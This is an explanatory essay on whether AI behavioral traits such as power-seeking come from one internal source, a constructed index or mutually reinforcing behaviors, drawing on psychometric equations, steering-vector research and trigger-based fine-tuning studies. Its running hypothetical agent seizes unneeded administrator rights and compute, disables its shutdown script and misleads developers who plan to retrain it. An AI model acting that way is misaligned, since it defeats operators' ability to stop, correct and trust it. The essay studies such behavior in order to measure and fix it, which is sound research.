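# Common-cause and cluster accounts of behavioral traits in AI systems

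## What do the common-cause and cluster accounts say about a trait?

The common-cause and cluster accounts are rival explanations of why several behaviors of an AI system go together. On the common-cause account, one internal source produces all of them. On the cluster account, they have no shared source and go together either because people have grouped them under one name or because each behavior helps bring about the others. The distinction comes from psychometrics, the theory of psychological measurement. In 1904 Charles Spearman proposed that a single general intelligence underlies people's scores on many mental tests, and psychologists still disagree about whether such a trait causes anything. The disagreement matters for AI because researchers now give language models batteries of tests and report the results as traits, such as a tendency to flatter users or seek power.

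A hypothetical language model works as an agent, with software that lets it run programs, spend money and send messages with little supervision. Across many tests, it gives itself administrator rights that its task does not require (power-seeking), rents more computing time than it can use (resource acquisition), disables the script that would stop it (shutdown resistance), and misleads developers who plan to retrain it toward other ends (goal-guarding). Researchers do use such categories. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), for example, measured power-seeking, resource acquisition and self-preservation as separate tendencies in a set of 24 in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. An observer would probably say that the agent has a drive for power. That description may name a cause, or it may only summarize the four behaviors.

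### One source, a summary, or mutual support

The reflective model is the oldest of the psychometric explanations. *Toward a Causal Interpretation of the Common Factor Model* (van Bork, Wijsen and Rhemtulla, 2017) explains it with intelligence tests. Nobody can observe intelligence directly, so psychologists infer it from answers to test items. They call the unobserved quantity a latent variable and the answers its indicators, and they assume that the latent variable causes the indicators. On this model, people who do well on one kind of item tend to do well on others because the same intelligence affects every answer. So among people of equal intelligence, vocabulary scores should not help predict arithmetic scores, because the only shared cause of the two is the same for everyone in the group.

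Under the reflective model, a single internal state of the agent, perhaps a standing preference for its own continued operation, causes both the disabled script and the extra computing time. Some psychometricians keep the statistics and drop the causal claim. Jonas and Markon treat the latent variable as just a convenient summary of what the indicators share, a view that Van Bork and colleagues dispute. Only the causal reading is a common-cause account, because a summary of four behaviors cannot produce them.

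Socioeconomic status is the usual example of a formative trait. The textbook chapter *Constructs and Latent Variables in Psychometrics* describes it as an index that researchers build from income, education and facts about occupation or housing. A pay rise raises a person's status because income is part of the index. It does not raise their education, and researchers do not suppose that an underlying status caused both the income and the education. Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, add that the parts of such an index need not share a concept, and that their coefficients are weights, not causal effects. They distinguish this case from another that often goes by the same name, in which divorce, a new job and a move may each cause a person's exposure to stress, and that exposure is something beyond the three events. If the agent's drive for power is an index, "it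 disabled the script because it has a drive for power" explains nothing, because disabling the script is one of the behaviors that make up the index.

On the network model, the indicators cause one another. *Deconstructing the construct* (Schmittmann, Cramer and colleagues, 2013) proposed this model for attributes such as depression, in which lack of sleep leads to fatigue, which leads to further symptoms. *A network theory of mental disorders* (Borsboom, 2017) turned the idea into a general theory and contrasts depression with lung cancer. A patient who coughs blood, feels chest pain and runs short of breath may have a tumor that causes all three symptoms, and if chemotherapy kills the tumor, the symptoms fade. Psychiatrists have searched without success for a similar common cause in most mental disorders, and Borsboom suggests that none exists and that the symptoms cause one another. For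 example, a delusion that others can read one's mind leads to suspicion and then to isolation, which removes the people who might have corrected the delusion.

The agent's behaviors could support one another in much the same way. Administrator rights make it easier to obtain computing time and to disable the stop script. An agent that keeps running has more time to gather resources, and one that keeps its present goals will continue to find those resources useful. The system doesn't need a general drive to seek power, but the causal links between the behaviors must be real. *The Network Theory of Psychiatric Disorders*, a critical assessment from 2021, notes that network theorists often justify a causal link, such as insomnia causing fatigue, by saying that it makes sense. Such intuitions are weak evidence about people and presumably even weaker evidence about neural networks.

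The cluster account covers both the formative and the network model, but the network model is a much stronger claim, because a network is a fact about the system and could turn out to be absent, while an index exists as soon as someone defines it. Jones, Heeren and McNally (2017), in a commentary on Borsboom's theory, describe a disorder as a whole and its symptoms as the parts. On their view, depression is real but isn't a further thing behind the symptoms. Philosophers have a broader notion, the homeostatic property cluster, for properties that some mechanism keeps together. It doesn't fit neatly into either the common-cause or the cluster account.

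Depression can illustrate all three models. A clinician may treat the symptoms as effects of one illness or as causes of each other. The official diagnostic rule, taken alone, is close to an index, because a patient qualifies with at least five of nine listed symptoms. Two patients can therefore have the same diagnosis with only one symptom in common. Two AI models with the same score for "power-seeking" may overlap just as little in their behavior if the score is a sum over different tests.

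### Traits, drives and triggered behavior

A trait is a lasting tendency to behave in related ways across many situations. A drive is a trait that pushes a system toward some kind of outcome. Rudeness can be a trait without being a drive, since a rude model need not be trying to bring anything about. If an agent has a drive to keep running, it should try other methods when one is blocked. For example, if it cannot disable a script that would stop it, it might copy itself elsewhere or argue with the operator. A set of fixed habits would look the same in an ordinary test but would stop at the first obstacle. Neither "trait" nor "drive" specifies what produces the tendency, so a drive could in principle have one source or several.

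Some behavior is not a lasting tendency. An agent may resist shutdown only when its instructions tell it to finish the task at any cost, in which case the resistance is partly due to the instructions. Training can also tie behavior to a narrow cue. Hunter and colleagues recount an experiment by Betley, Warncke and others, who fine-tuned models to write insecure code whenever a certain trigger appeared. The models then misbehaved across a broad range of subjects, but only when the trigger was present. This result does not fit neatly into either account, because the misbehavior was broad, as if from one source, but also conditional. A common cause therefore need not be active all the time.

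Borsboom's theory makes a related distinction between grief and depression. Grief can produce the same symptoms as major depression. These symptoms subside as the loss recedes if the network connecting them is weak, but in a strongly connected network they sustain each other after the triggering event has passed. The corresponding test for the agent is to remove the provoking instruction and see whether the four behaviors subside within the same run.

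### How developers make a language model and how researchers alter one

A language model is a neural network, a program that passes numbers through many layers of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is called a weight, and training adjusts the weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the network predicts the next fragment of passages from an immense body of text, much of it from the internet, and an algorithm changes the weights to reduce the error. Weeks or months of this produce a base model, which can continue almost any kind of document, including a story about a machine that resists being shut down.

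Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or an agent. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a scoring procedure rewards some and penalizes others, and the algorithm makes outputs like the rewarded ones more likely. The score may reflect human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check of the result. Any of these stages could have linked the agent's four behaviors. Human text contains many ambitious characters who hoard wealth and try to stay in office, and training on long tasks with a reward at the end may favor an agent that gathers resources and keeps running.

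Weights normally stay fixed once training ends. Activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes an input, change with every word. A model's lasting traits must therefore depend on its weights, while its activations show what is happening in one conversation.

Researchers can intervene on a model's activations directly. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical procedure. The researchers prompt a model to answer in an evil manner and then in a harmless one, and use a second model to check that the answers fit. They average the activations at one layer over each set of answers and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction, a list of numbers that marks how the network's internal state differs between the two manners. When they add a scaled copy of this direction to the model's activations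 while it answers neutral questions, its answers become more evil. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) notes that researchers can also use the same direction to read a model's activations, by measuring how far a new set points along it.

Projection instead removes a direction from the network's activations. The researcher calculates how much of the activations lies along that direction and subtracts that part. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) describes one such method, directional ablation, which Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2024. Researchers can also apply projection to weight updates, which stops training from moving the model along the chosen direction.

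Psychologists have nothing comparable to steering. Van Bork and colleagues point out that nobody can turn a person's intelligence up or down to see whether the test answers change. Alcohol doesn't provide a clean test, because it could impair each answer directly rather than by lowering intelligence. Steering has the same ambiguity. If adding one direction makes the agent both hoard computing time and resist shutdown, it may have strengthened a shared source or acted on two separate mechanisms. According to *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), researchers compute candidate directions at many layers and word positions and often keep the one with the strongest or most interpretable effect. A direction chosen for its effect on behavior is a good tool, but its success is weaker evidence that the model ordinarily relies on it.

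### What depends on the answer

Safety testers cannot try every situation, so they would like a few tests to stand for many. If one source produces the agent's four behaviors, a good shutdown test also gives information about resource acquisition, and it gives more when both behaviors depend closely on the source. If the drive is an index of the four behaviors, leaving out the resource test leaves out part of the trait, and additional shutdown tests cannot replace it. If the behaviors form a network, testing one with strong links to the rest gives more information than testing one with weak links.

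The more practical question is how to repair a trait. Suppose developers train the agent to accept shutdown. This may also make it less eager for computing time, or it may remove only one sign of a source that remains intact, as cough syrup can relieve a cough without treating the tumor that causes it. Borsboom lists three ways to treat a symptom network: change a symptom, remove an outside trigger, or weaken the link between two symptoms. Only a common-cause account adds a fourth, which is to find and remove the source.

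The accounts also give interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, different things to look for. A common cause should correspond to some internal state whose removal weakens all four behaviors. If the trait is only an index, no particular internal state corresponds to it. For the network account, *Measurement targets for network constructs in psychopathology* proposes measuring, among other things, the structure of the connections and the network's current state in a case of depression. The equivalent for the agent would be a map of which behaviors make which others more likely, and a search for a single "power-seeking" direction could miss these links entirely.

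### Correlation, mechanism and history

Much of the confusion about AI traits comes from treating three questions as one: which behaviors correlate across models, what causes what inside a single model, and what linked the behaviors during training.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, show how easy it is to confuse the first two questions. The evidence that a less intelligent Einstein would have done worse on an IQ test comes from comparing people who differ in intelligence, although the claim sounds like one about how Einstein's own mind works. Height does have an effect within one person, since platform shoes would let Einstein himself reach a higher shelf. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected in 2015 that any latent variable that is a cause must be a cause within the individual. Borsboom, in *What is causal about individual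 differences?*, credits this argument with spelling out how strong the assumptions behind latent variable models are. Whether or not Weinberger is right, a correlation across people does not establish what causes the behavior of any one person.

In language models, too, a correlation across models does not show whether the behaviors share a cause within each model. Suppose that fifty models take the four tests and the scores rise and fall together. This could happen because some companies train against all four behaviors and others against none. The common cause would then be the thoroughness of the company's training, which lies outside the models, and each model might contain four unrelated mechanisms. Conversely, if all fifty models had the same internal source at the same strength, it would produce no correlation across models, because something that does not vary cannot explain differences.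 Correlations are also limited as evidence about groups, because quite different causal arrangements can produce identical correlations.

The original cause of a trait may differ from what now maintains it. The death of a spouse, for example, may start a depression that sleeplessness and fatigue then sustain by reinforcing each other. Likewise, training may have instilled the agent's behaviors together, through a single kind of example, but left several mechanisms behind, or it may have taught them one by one and ended with a shared mechanism. Moskvoretskii and colleagues supply some direct evidence on timing. They extracted directions for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) from 17 checkpoints, or saved stages, of the pretraining of OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion weights. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining, and directions from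 early checkpoints could still steer the post-trained model, which had evidently kept them from pretraining. But evil reached its full steering effect early, while humor had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The experiment dated each direction separately and did not include power-seeking or resistance to shutdown. Even if it had, the dates would not show whether those two behaviors share a direction, which is a question about mechanism.

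## Why can correlations alone not choose between the accounts?

Correlations alone cannot show which account is right because each account can produce the same correlations. Some versions of the three models predict exactly the same correlations, so even perfect measurements of every AI system ever built would fit them equally well. The equations show which versions these are and which ones a researcher can still tell apart.

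### The equation for a shared source

The reflective model has one equation for each indicator:

$$x_i = \lambda_i \eta + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the score on indicator $i$, such as how often an AI system disables a stop script, and $\eta$ (eta) is the latent variable. The loading $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly the indicator depends on the latent variable. The last term, $\varepsilon_i$, collects everything else that affects this one indicator, including errors of measurement. Suppose that researchers rescale the scores and $\eta$ to have a variance of 1, and that the $\varepsilon$ terms are unrelated to $\eta$ and to one another. Two indicators then have only $\eta$ in common, and their correlation is the product of their loadings:

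$$r_{ij} = \lambda_i \lambda_j$$

Among systems with the same value of $\eta$ the indicators do not correlate, which psychometricians call local independence. Nobody observes $\eta$, so nobody can check it directly, but the model also restricts the correlations that researchers do observe. Take four indicators and multiply the correlation of the first pair by the correlation of the second pair. The result contains all four loadings once, and so does the result for any other way of pairing them:

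$$r_{12}r_{34} = r_{13}r_{24} = r_{14}r_{23}$$

The correlations among four indicators can be multiplied in pairs so that each product involves all four indicators, which gives three products. The difference between two of these products is called a tetrad, and in a model with one latent variable every tetrad is zero. For example, loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 give correlations ranging from 0.42 to 0.72, yet each product is 0.302. Spearman used this zero-tetrad condition to test his theory of general intelligence. Three indicators are too few for the test, since researchers can usually find three loadings that reproduce three positive correlations exactly.

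### The equation for an index

The formative model puts the trait on the left-hand side:

$$\eta = \sum_i \gamma_i x_i + \zeta$$

Each $\gamma_i$ is the weight of one indicator, and $\zeta$ (zeta) is whatever else contributes to the trait. A plain index, such as socioeconomic status, has no $\zeta$. The equation with $\zeta$ fits Bollen and Bauldry's example of exposure to stress.

In both versions the indicators are inputs, and the equation does not explain why they correlate. They could correlate at 0.9, at zero or negatively, so no pattern of correlations among them can count for or against a formative model.

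### Equations for a network

Network researchers usually start from partial correlations. The partial correlation of two indicators is the correlation that remains after allowing for all the other indicators. If shutdown resistance and goal-guarding correlate only because both go with power-seeking, their partial correlation is zero and the network has no line between them. To obtain all the partial correlations at once, researchers invert the matrix of ordinary correlations. If $k_{ij}$ are the entries of the inverse, then

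$$\omega_{ij} = \frac{-k_{ij}}{\sqrt{k_{ii}k_{jj}}}$$

For behaviors that are simply present or absent, researchers use the Ising model, which the physicists Wilhelm Lenz and Ernst Ising developed in the 1920s to describe magnets. Each particle in a magnet points up or down and tends to line up with its neighbors. If $x_i$ is +1 when an agent shows behavior $i$ and −1 when it does not, the probability of a whole pattern of behavior is

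$$p(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_i \mu_i x_i + \sum_{i<j}\sigma_{ij}x_i x_j\Big)$$

The number $\mu_i$ is the tendency of behavior $i$ to occur regardless of the others, and a positive $\sigma_{ij}$ means that behaviors $i$ and $j$ tend to be present or absent together. $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. *An Introduction to Network Psychometrics* (Marsman, Borsboom and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the model with five symptoms of depression and generalized anxiety. Sleep problems belong to both disorders and are the only link between them, so chronic worry and depressed mood correlate, but only through sleep problems.

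Neither formula is causal in itself. Both describe which things go together, and a network theorist adds the claim that they do so because they affect one another. The mutualism model has this claim built in. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), took the idea from ecology. Suppose that lakes with clearer water also have more fish and more kinds of plants. A statistician could extract a general factor of lake quality from these measurements, but a biologist would look for ways in which the parts of a lake sustain one another. Van der Maas and colleagues proposed that mental abilities do the same as a child develops. Better short-term memory, for instance, helps a child to find better strategies, and those strategies make memory more efficient. In their equation each ability $x_i$ grows toward a limit, and the other abilities help it along:

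$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\Big(1-\frac{x_i}{K_i}\Big) + a_i\sum_{j\neq i} M_{ij}\frac{x_j x_i}{K_i}$$

The first part is ordinary limited growth, with speed $a_i$ and a ceiling $K_i$ that a person's biology might set. The second part is the help, where $M_{ij}$ is the benefit that ability $i$ draws from ability $j$. Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero, which happens when

$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j\neq i} M_{ij}x_j$$

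So each of an adult's abilities equals its own ceiling plus what the other abilities contribute. It no longer depends on the speed of growth or the starting level.

The researchers simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. They drew each person's 16 ceilings independently, so a high ceiling for memory did not predict a high or low ceiling for language, and set every $M_{ij}$ to 0.05. The adult abilities correlated at about 0.5, and a model with one general factor fit the data well. A second simulation, with correlated ceilings and no mutual help, produced nearly the same results. When the researchers removed both the help and the correlated ceilings, the correlations disappeared.

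People in the first simulation still differ in overall ability, because some are randomly assigned higher ceilings on average and their abilities strengthen one another. But one person may do well because of an exceptional memory and another because of language. If there were a true general factor, two people with the same overall ability would have the same amount of that factor.

### Four behaviors that correlate at 0.49

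Suppose researchers measure the agent's four behaviors (power-seeking, resource acquisition, shutdown resistance and goal-guarding) in a very large number of AI systems and find that every pair correlates at 0.49.

A single source explains this easily. If each behavior has a loading of 0.7, each correlation is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

A complete network, in which every behavior has a line to every other, explains it equally well. To find the partial correlation of two behaviors, first allow for one of the remaining two, which leaves

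$$\frac{0.49-0.49^2}{1-0.49^2} = 0.329$$

Controlling for the last behavior in the same way lowers the partial correlation from 0.329 to 0.247. By symmetry, all six partial correlations are 0.247, and a network with these values reproduces the correlation of 0.49 for every pair.

The third explanation is a causal loop, in which each behavior has a direct effect of size $b$ on each of the other three and also varies for independent reasons of its own:

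$$x_i = b\sum_{j\neq i}x_j + e_i$$

This is the mutualism model after growth has stopped, with $e_i$ in place of the ceilings. The loop amplifies changes that all four behaviors share by a factor of $1/(1-3b)$, because each behavior receives support from three others. It dampens differences between behaviors by a factor of $1/(1+b)$. Variances go with the square of these factors. For four scores that all correlate at $r$, shared variation exceeds variation in the differences by a ratio of $(1+3r)/(1-r)$. So the loop matches the observed correlations when

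$$\Big(\frac{1+b}{1-3b}\Big)^2 = \frac{1+3(0.49)}{1-0.49} = 4.84$$

and the solution is $b = 0.158$. Such a small effect is enough because it runs in both directions and also travels through the other two behaviors. The direct effect is also well below the partial correlation of 0.247, so anyone who read the lines of the estimated network as causal effects would overstate them by more than half.

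A fourth explanation comes from Godfrey Thomson, who argued in 1916 that every mental test draws on many small, unrelated processes and that tests correlate because they share some of these processes. If each of the agent's behaviors drew at random on 49 percent of a large pool of equally important components, any two would share 49 percent of their components and correlate at 0.49, even though they had no single source and no behavior affected another. Van der Maas and colleagues list the main objections to this theory for intelligence. Some very narrow tests load highly on the general factor, some seemingly unrelated tests correlate strongly, and brain damage can impair one ability while sparing others. Whether any of these objections applies to neural networks is an empirical question.

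All these explanations predict the same six correlations. If the scores are normally distributed, their means, variances and correlations describe them completely, so no further analysis of the same scores could distinguish between the explanations. A formative model is also compatible with the data, but it would be compatible with any data.

### How far the equivalence reaches

For normally distributed scores, any model with one latent variable implies a correlation matrix, and inverting that matrix always gives a network that fits exactly as well. The match in the example therefore does not depend on its symmetry.

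For behaviors that are present or absent, the proof uses a neat substitution. Epskamp, Maris, Waldorp and Borsboom (2016), in *Network Psychometrics*, related the Ising model to standard psychometric models, and Marsman and colleagues worked out the details. They begin with an Ising model in which all connections are equally strong. The terms for the pairs then combine into $\sigma x_+^2$, where $x_+$ is the sum of all the $x_i$. This square is what ties the behaviors together. But the mathematician Mark Kac had noticed in the 1960s that one can replace the exponential of a square by an integral over a new variable $\theta$ (theta):

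$$e^{a^2} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\,e^{2a\theta-\theta^2}\,d\theta$$

Substituting $a = \sqrt{\sigma}\,x_+$ removes the square and leaves a separate factor inside the integral for each behavior, of the form $\exp\{x_i(\mu_i + 2\sqrt{\sigma}\,\theta)\}$. The behaviors are therefore independent for a fixed value of $\theta$, which is local independence again. Here $\theta$ acts as a latent variable, although it came from rewriting the magnet's formula and not from adding a common cause. The result is the Rasch model, a standard model for scoring exams, in which the chance of a correct answer depends only on the student's ability and the difficulty of the question.

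The same method works for an Ising model with unequal connections, but it may require several latent variables, and these are not unique. Marsman and colleagues show two sets of loadings that look very different but imply exactly the same probabilities for the data, which is a reason not to read much into the loadings of any one solution.

Kruis and Maris (2016), in *Three representations of the Ising model*, add selection to shared sources and mutual influence as a possible explanation for correlations. Even if behaviors are independent, they can correlate among the cases researchers see if those cases were selected. For example, a company might discard candidate systems that are bold in some respects and timid in others, because customers dislike inconsistency. The four behaviors would then correlate positively among the systems it releases. Kruis and Maris proved that a selection rule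 of this general kind yields the same distribution as the Ising model and hence as the latent variable model. The rule matters, because selection on a simple total would make independent behaviors correlate negatively, as Marsman and colleagues point out.

Kruis and Maris conclude that these are one model with three interpretations. This is true of the formulas but misleading about the world, because at most one interpretation may describe how a given set of data arose. Marsman and colleagues more carefully describe the equivalence as one between statistical models for a given data set, and they note that researchers can often distinguish between the theories by intervening on an indicator.

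### What correlations can still rule out

A shared source and a suitably matched network produce exactly the same correlations. But many networks have no match among models with one latent variable. For example, Van der Maas and colleagues say that no factor model reproduces the case where abilities support each other in a circle.

Suppose four of the agent's behaviors form a circular network, in which power-seeking is linked to resource acquisition, resource acquisition to shutdown resistance, shutdown resistance to goal-guarding, and goal-guarding back to power-seeking. The partial correlation is 0.4 between linked behaviors and zero between the others. Linked behaviors then correlate at 0.59 and opposite behaviors at 0.47. All the correlations are positive and of similar size, so a casual reader would probably see one trait. But the three ways of splitting the behaviors into two pairs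 give correlation products of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.22. Because these products are not all equal, the tetrads do not all vanish, and a single common cause cannot be the whole explanation.

Missing lines can help distinguish a network from a common cause. In a model with one latent variable and positive loadings, every partial correlation is smaller than the ordinary correlation but still positive, because the remaining indicators measure the latent variable imperfectly and cannot fully account for what two indicators share. A sparse network, one with many missing lines, has some partial correlations of zero, and others may be larger than the ordinary correlations or have the opposite sign. Van Bork, Rhemtulla and colleagues (2019), in *Latent Variable Models and Networks*, derive three predictions on which the models differ and propose a test that compares how likely each model makes the data.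 Because the test compares a sparse network with a single factor, it cannot help with a complete network like the one in the example.

The distribution of the latent variable is another clue. Researchers usually assume a bell curve, but the $\theta$ from Kac's substitution has two humps when the connections are strong, because a strongly connected network tends to have nearly all its behaviors on or nearly all off. Marsman and colleagues simulated networks of 20 variables with 10,000 cases each. The bell-curve model fit well when connections were weak and failed once their strength passed about 0.033. Allowing two humps improved the fit considerably. A defender of the common-cause account could still explain the two humps by saying that the common cause itself comes in two types, high and low.

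Such tests also need a lot of data. With fifty cases, the standard error of a correlation near 0.5 is about 0.11, almost as large as the gap between 0.59 and 0.47 that distinguishes the circle from a single source. Van Bork and co-authors raised a related worry that research on general factors of mental illness, personality and intelligence mostly compares models that are almost statistically indistinguishable, so small accidents of sampling can lead to very different theories. Kan, De Jonge and colleagues conclude in *How to compare psychometric factor and network models* that standard programs for latent variable models are not suitable for comparing psychometric networks.

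Researchers need not choose a pure model in advance. *Generalized Network Psychometrics* (Epskamp, Rhemtulla and Borsboom, 2017) combines latent variable and network models in two ways. In one, the latent variables form a network among themselves. In the other, indicators share a latent variable and also have direct links. The agent's behaviors could well be mixed in this second way, with one weak common source and a strong link between administrator rights and computing time. Researchers can use the combined models to test for such a link, but the models do not remove the equivalences, because a latent variable in the best-fitting model may still stand in for a dense group of mutual effects.

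A good fit is weak evidence for a general factor, even when the model also includes group factors beneath it. Van der Maas and colleagues divided their 16 simulated abilities into four groups, with mutual benefits of 0.08 within a group and 0.02 between groups. Factor analysis found four group factors, and a general factor above them fit well, although the simulation contained no factors. In another simulation, they first made one ability strongly influence all the others, then made all the others influence it. That ability had the highest loading on the general factor both times. If shutdown resistance had the highest loading in a battery of AI tests, it could be driving the other behaviors or merely be their most frequent result.

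Measurements taken at different times can provide some further evidence. In the mutualism model, abilities start out uncorrelated and become correlated as they develop, and early scores hardly predict adult ones. A strong general factor in infancy would therefore be a problem for the theory, as its proposers acknowledge. Researchers could look for a comparable pattern across checkpoints saved during a language model's training. Finding one would only be suggestive, because a common source might also form gradually.

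### The dispute within psychometrics

Since the data allow several answers, psychometricians disagree about which to believe by default. In 2004 Borsboom and two co-authors held that a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and variations in that attribute cause variations in the scores. This standard works well for a thermometer, where heat makes the mercury expand, and it seems reasonable for tests of working memory. But Borsboom later stopped trying to apply it to broad attributes such as general intelligence and neuroticism, after failing to find a believable account of how general intelligence causes someone to know who wrote the *Iliad*. The same standard is useful for AI traits. A researcher who attributes the disabled stop script to a drive for power should be able to describe, at least in outline, the steps from the drive to the command that disabled the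 script.

Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom argue in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (2014) that if mutualism is right about intelligence, an IQ score is an index like the Dow Jones average, which results from the fortunes of companies and does not cause them. They expect the search for a gene or a brain area for general intelligence to be fruitless. Test makers would choose subtests for how well they predict success at school or work. On this view, the network model, which explains the correlations, is compatible with the formative model, which describes the score. They still allow that a component such as working memory may be a real common cause of scores on its own tests.

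Cramer and colleagues argued for a cluster account of personality in their 2012 paper *Dimensions of Normal Personality as Networks in Search of Equilibrium*. Its subtitle, "You Can't Like Parties if You Don't Like People", gives the basic idea. Liking people leads someone to parties, where they meet more people to like, and extraversion is the name for a group of closely connected feelings, thoughts and actions like these. This account has the advantage of describing how the parts connect, which the statement "extraversion causes party-going" does not. But some of the connections may not be causal. Someone who says that they like parties and that they liked the last one is partly answering the same question twice. Similarly, two questions about shutdown in a test of a language model can correlate simply because they use similar words.

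The formative model has had the most trouble gaining acceptance as measurement. An equation with both $\eta$ and $\zeta$ contains two unknowns, so researchers can estimate the weights only by adding outcomes that the trait affects, normally at least two. Howell, Breivik and Wilcox objected in 2007 that the weights then depend on which outcomes the researchers add. If one team chose financial losses and another chose failed shutdowns, they would weight the four behaviors differently but both call the result a drive for power. *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators* (Bollen and Diamantopoulos, 2017) replies that a construct exists independently of its measures, that theory must determine whether an indicator causes the construct or results from it, and that reflective indicators are open to the same kind of confusion. This is a reasonable defense of something like exposure to stress, but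 a much weaker defense of a score made by adding up four tests.

Another criticism of network models is that their results do not replicate. Forbes, Wright, Markon and Krueger (2017) compared networks of depression and anxiety symptoms between two large surveys, and between random halves of each survey, and judged the networks unreliable. Borsboom and others reanalyzed the same data and found that the networks replicated very well. They attributed the disagreement to mistakes in estimating some networks and to the interviews, which skipped the remaining symptoms when people denied the main ones. The reanalysis answers the charge of unreliability well, but replicating a partial correlation does not show that it reflects a causal link.

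In the same year, Steinley, Hoffman, Brusco and Sher tried to measure how much of a network could be due to chance. They shuffled the data while keeping each person's number of symptoms and each symptom's overall frequency. Many features of the estimated networks also appeared in the shuffled data. Network researchers objected to the comparison because people with many symptoms still have many after the shuffling, so the symptoms still go together, just as they would if a single latent variable caused them all. The shuffled data follow the Rasch model, which has a single latent variable, so the procedure compared the networks with a shared source rather than with chance.

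## What does each account predict when one behavior is changed?

Changing one behavior can distinguish accounts that correlations cannot. The shared-source, network and index accounts predict different results, but how much they differ depends on the method of changing it. The predictions differ widely if a researcher forces the behavior to a new level, but much less if a developer trains it there, which is how people usually change AI systems.

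### Forcing one behavior to a new level

Suppose a researcher studies the same four behaviors, which all correlate with each other at 0.49. The researcher forces power-seeking to one standard deviation above its average, whatever the system would otherwise have done, and changes nothing else directly.

If one source causes all four behaviors, changing power-seeking does not change the other three. Power-seeking is an effect of the source, and changing an effect does not change its cause, just as warming a thermometer with a match does not heat the room.

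In the causal loop they do move. Each of the other three receives direct support of size $b = 0.158$ from power-seeking, and also receives support from the two others, which are rising too. If each rises by $d$, then

$$d = b + 2bd, \qquad d = \frac{b}{1-2b} = \frac{0.158}{1-2(0.158)} \approx 0.23$$

When nobody intervenes, both models predict that a system one standard deviation above average in power-seeking will be 0.49 standard deviations above average in each of the other three behaviors. The loop model predicts that forcing power-seeking up by one standard deviation would raise the others by only about half that much, while the common-cause model predicts no effect on them. The gap between the models widens as the researcher forces more behaviors. In the loop model, raising two behaviors by one standard deviation raises the other two by 0.38, and raising three raises the last by 0.47.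 In the common-cause model, the behaviors that aren't forced still don't change.

Raising the latent variable by one standard deviation raises all four behaviors by their loading, 0.7. The loop has no latent variable, but an outside influence on all four behaviors could have the same effect. Because the loop amplifies shared changes by a factor of 1.9, a push of 0.37 on each behavior raises them all by 0.7. So steering that raises all four by the same amount fits both accounts.

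The formative model predicts only how the score changes. If the drive for power is the average of the four behaviors, forcing one up by one standard deviation raises the average by a quarter of that amount, but the model doesn't predict what happens to the other three. Raising the score itself isn't a definite intervention. *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* uses the example of total cholesterol, which combines a kind that protects against heart disease with a kind that promotes it. Raising total cholesterol has no single result, because a person can reach the same total in several ways, with different effects on the heart. Raising the drive for power has the same problem if the drive is a sum of test scores.

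### Training one behavior

Developers usually change a behavior through gradient descent rather than by setting it directly to a chosen level. Gradient descent changes each weight slightly, in proportion to how much that weight affects the training score. Nothing in this procedure limits the changes to the parts of the model that serve only the trained behavior.

A small calculation shows the consequence. Write each behavior as

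$$x_i = \lambda_i\eta + \alpha_i$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the part of the system that affects behavior $i$ alone, and suppose that training can change both $\eta$ and the $\alpha$ terms. One unit of $\eta$ changes power-seeking, $x_1$, by 0.7, and one unit of $\alpha_1$ changes it by 1. A step of gradient descent on power-seeking therefore moves $\eta$ in proportion to 0.7 and $\alpha_1$ in proportion to 1. Power-seeking moves by 0.7 × 0.7 + 1 = 1.49, and each of the others by 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The ratio of spillover to direct effect is

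$$\frac{0.49}{1+0.49} \approx 0.33$$

A common cause thus predicts no spillover when a researcher forces a behavior and substantial spillover when a developer trains it. The loop predicts a ratio of 0.23 if training changes only what feeds directly into power-seeking. Only a precise experiment could distinguish this from the common cause's 0.33, and both numbers are uncertain. The common cause's ratio falls to 0.23 if the shared source learns about 0.6 times as fast as the separate parts, and to 0.05 if it learns a tenth as fast. It rises to 0.83 if the shared source learns ten times as fast.

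The loop's ratio can also change. Training that rewards a whole run in which the agent obtained administrator rights may strengthen anything in the run that helped, including the agent's tendency to gather resources. If gradient descent can adjust the separate inputs to all four behaviors in this way, the loop's ratio rises to 0.49. Thomson's theory of many small shared components also gives 0.49, because a training step on one behavior changes all its components, and any other behavior uses 49 percent of them.

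Spillover after training does not refute a common cause, and neither does its absence, because the common cause may have been slow to change during training. Researchers have measured a good deal of spillover in language models, but the amount alone is weak evidence for which account is right.

### Predictions that do differ

Some other tests separate the accounts better. The table leaves out the index, which makes no prediction about any of them.

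| Test | One shared source | Behaviors that support one another |
|---|---|---|
| **Source held fixed:** train one behavior while keeping the suspected source constant | Spillover stops | Spillover continues |
| **Symmetry:** force A and watch B, then force B and watch A | No effect either way | An effect, possibly in one direction only |
| **Order of onset:** train different behaviors and note which others follow first | The others appear in much the same order each time | The order depends on where training began |
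| **Removal:** block one behavior | The rest stay as they were | The rest weaken, close neighbors most |
| **Persistence:** stop the push | The behaviors last as long as the source stays changed | They fade if links are weak and can sustain one another if links are strong |
| **Recovery:** block all four for a time, then stop | All four return | If links are strong, they may stay away |

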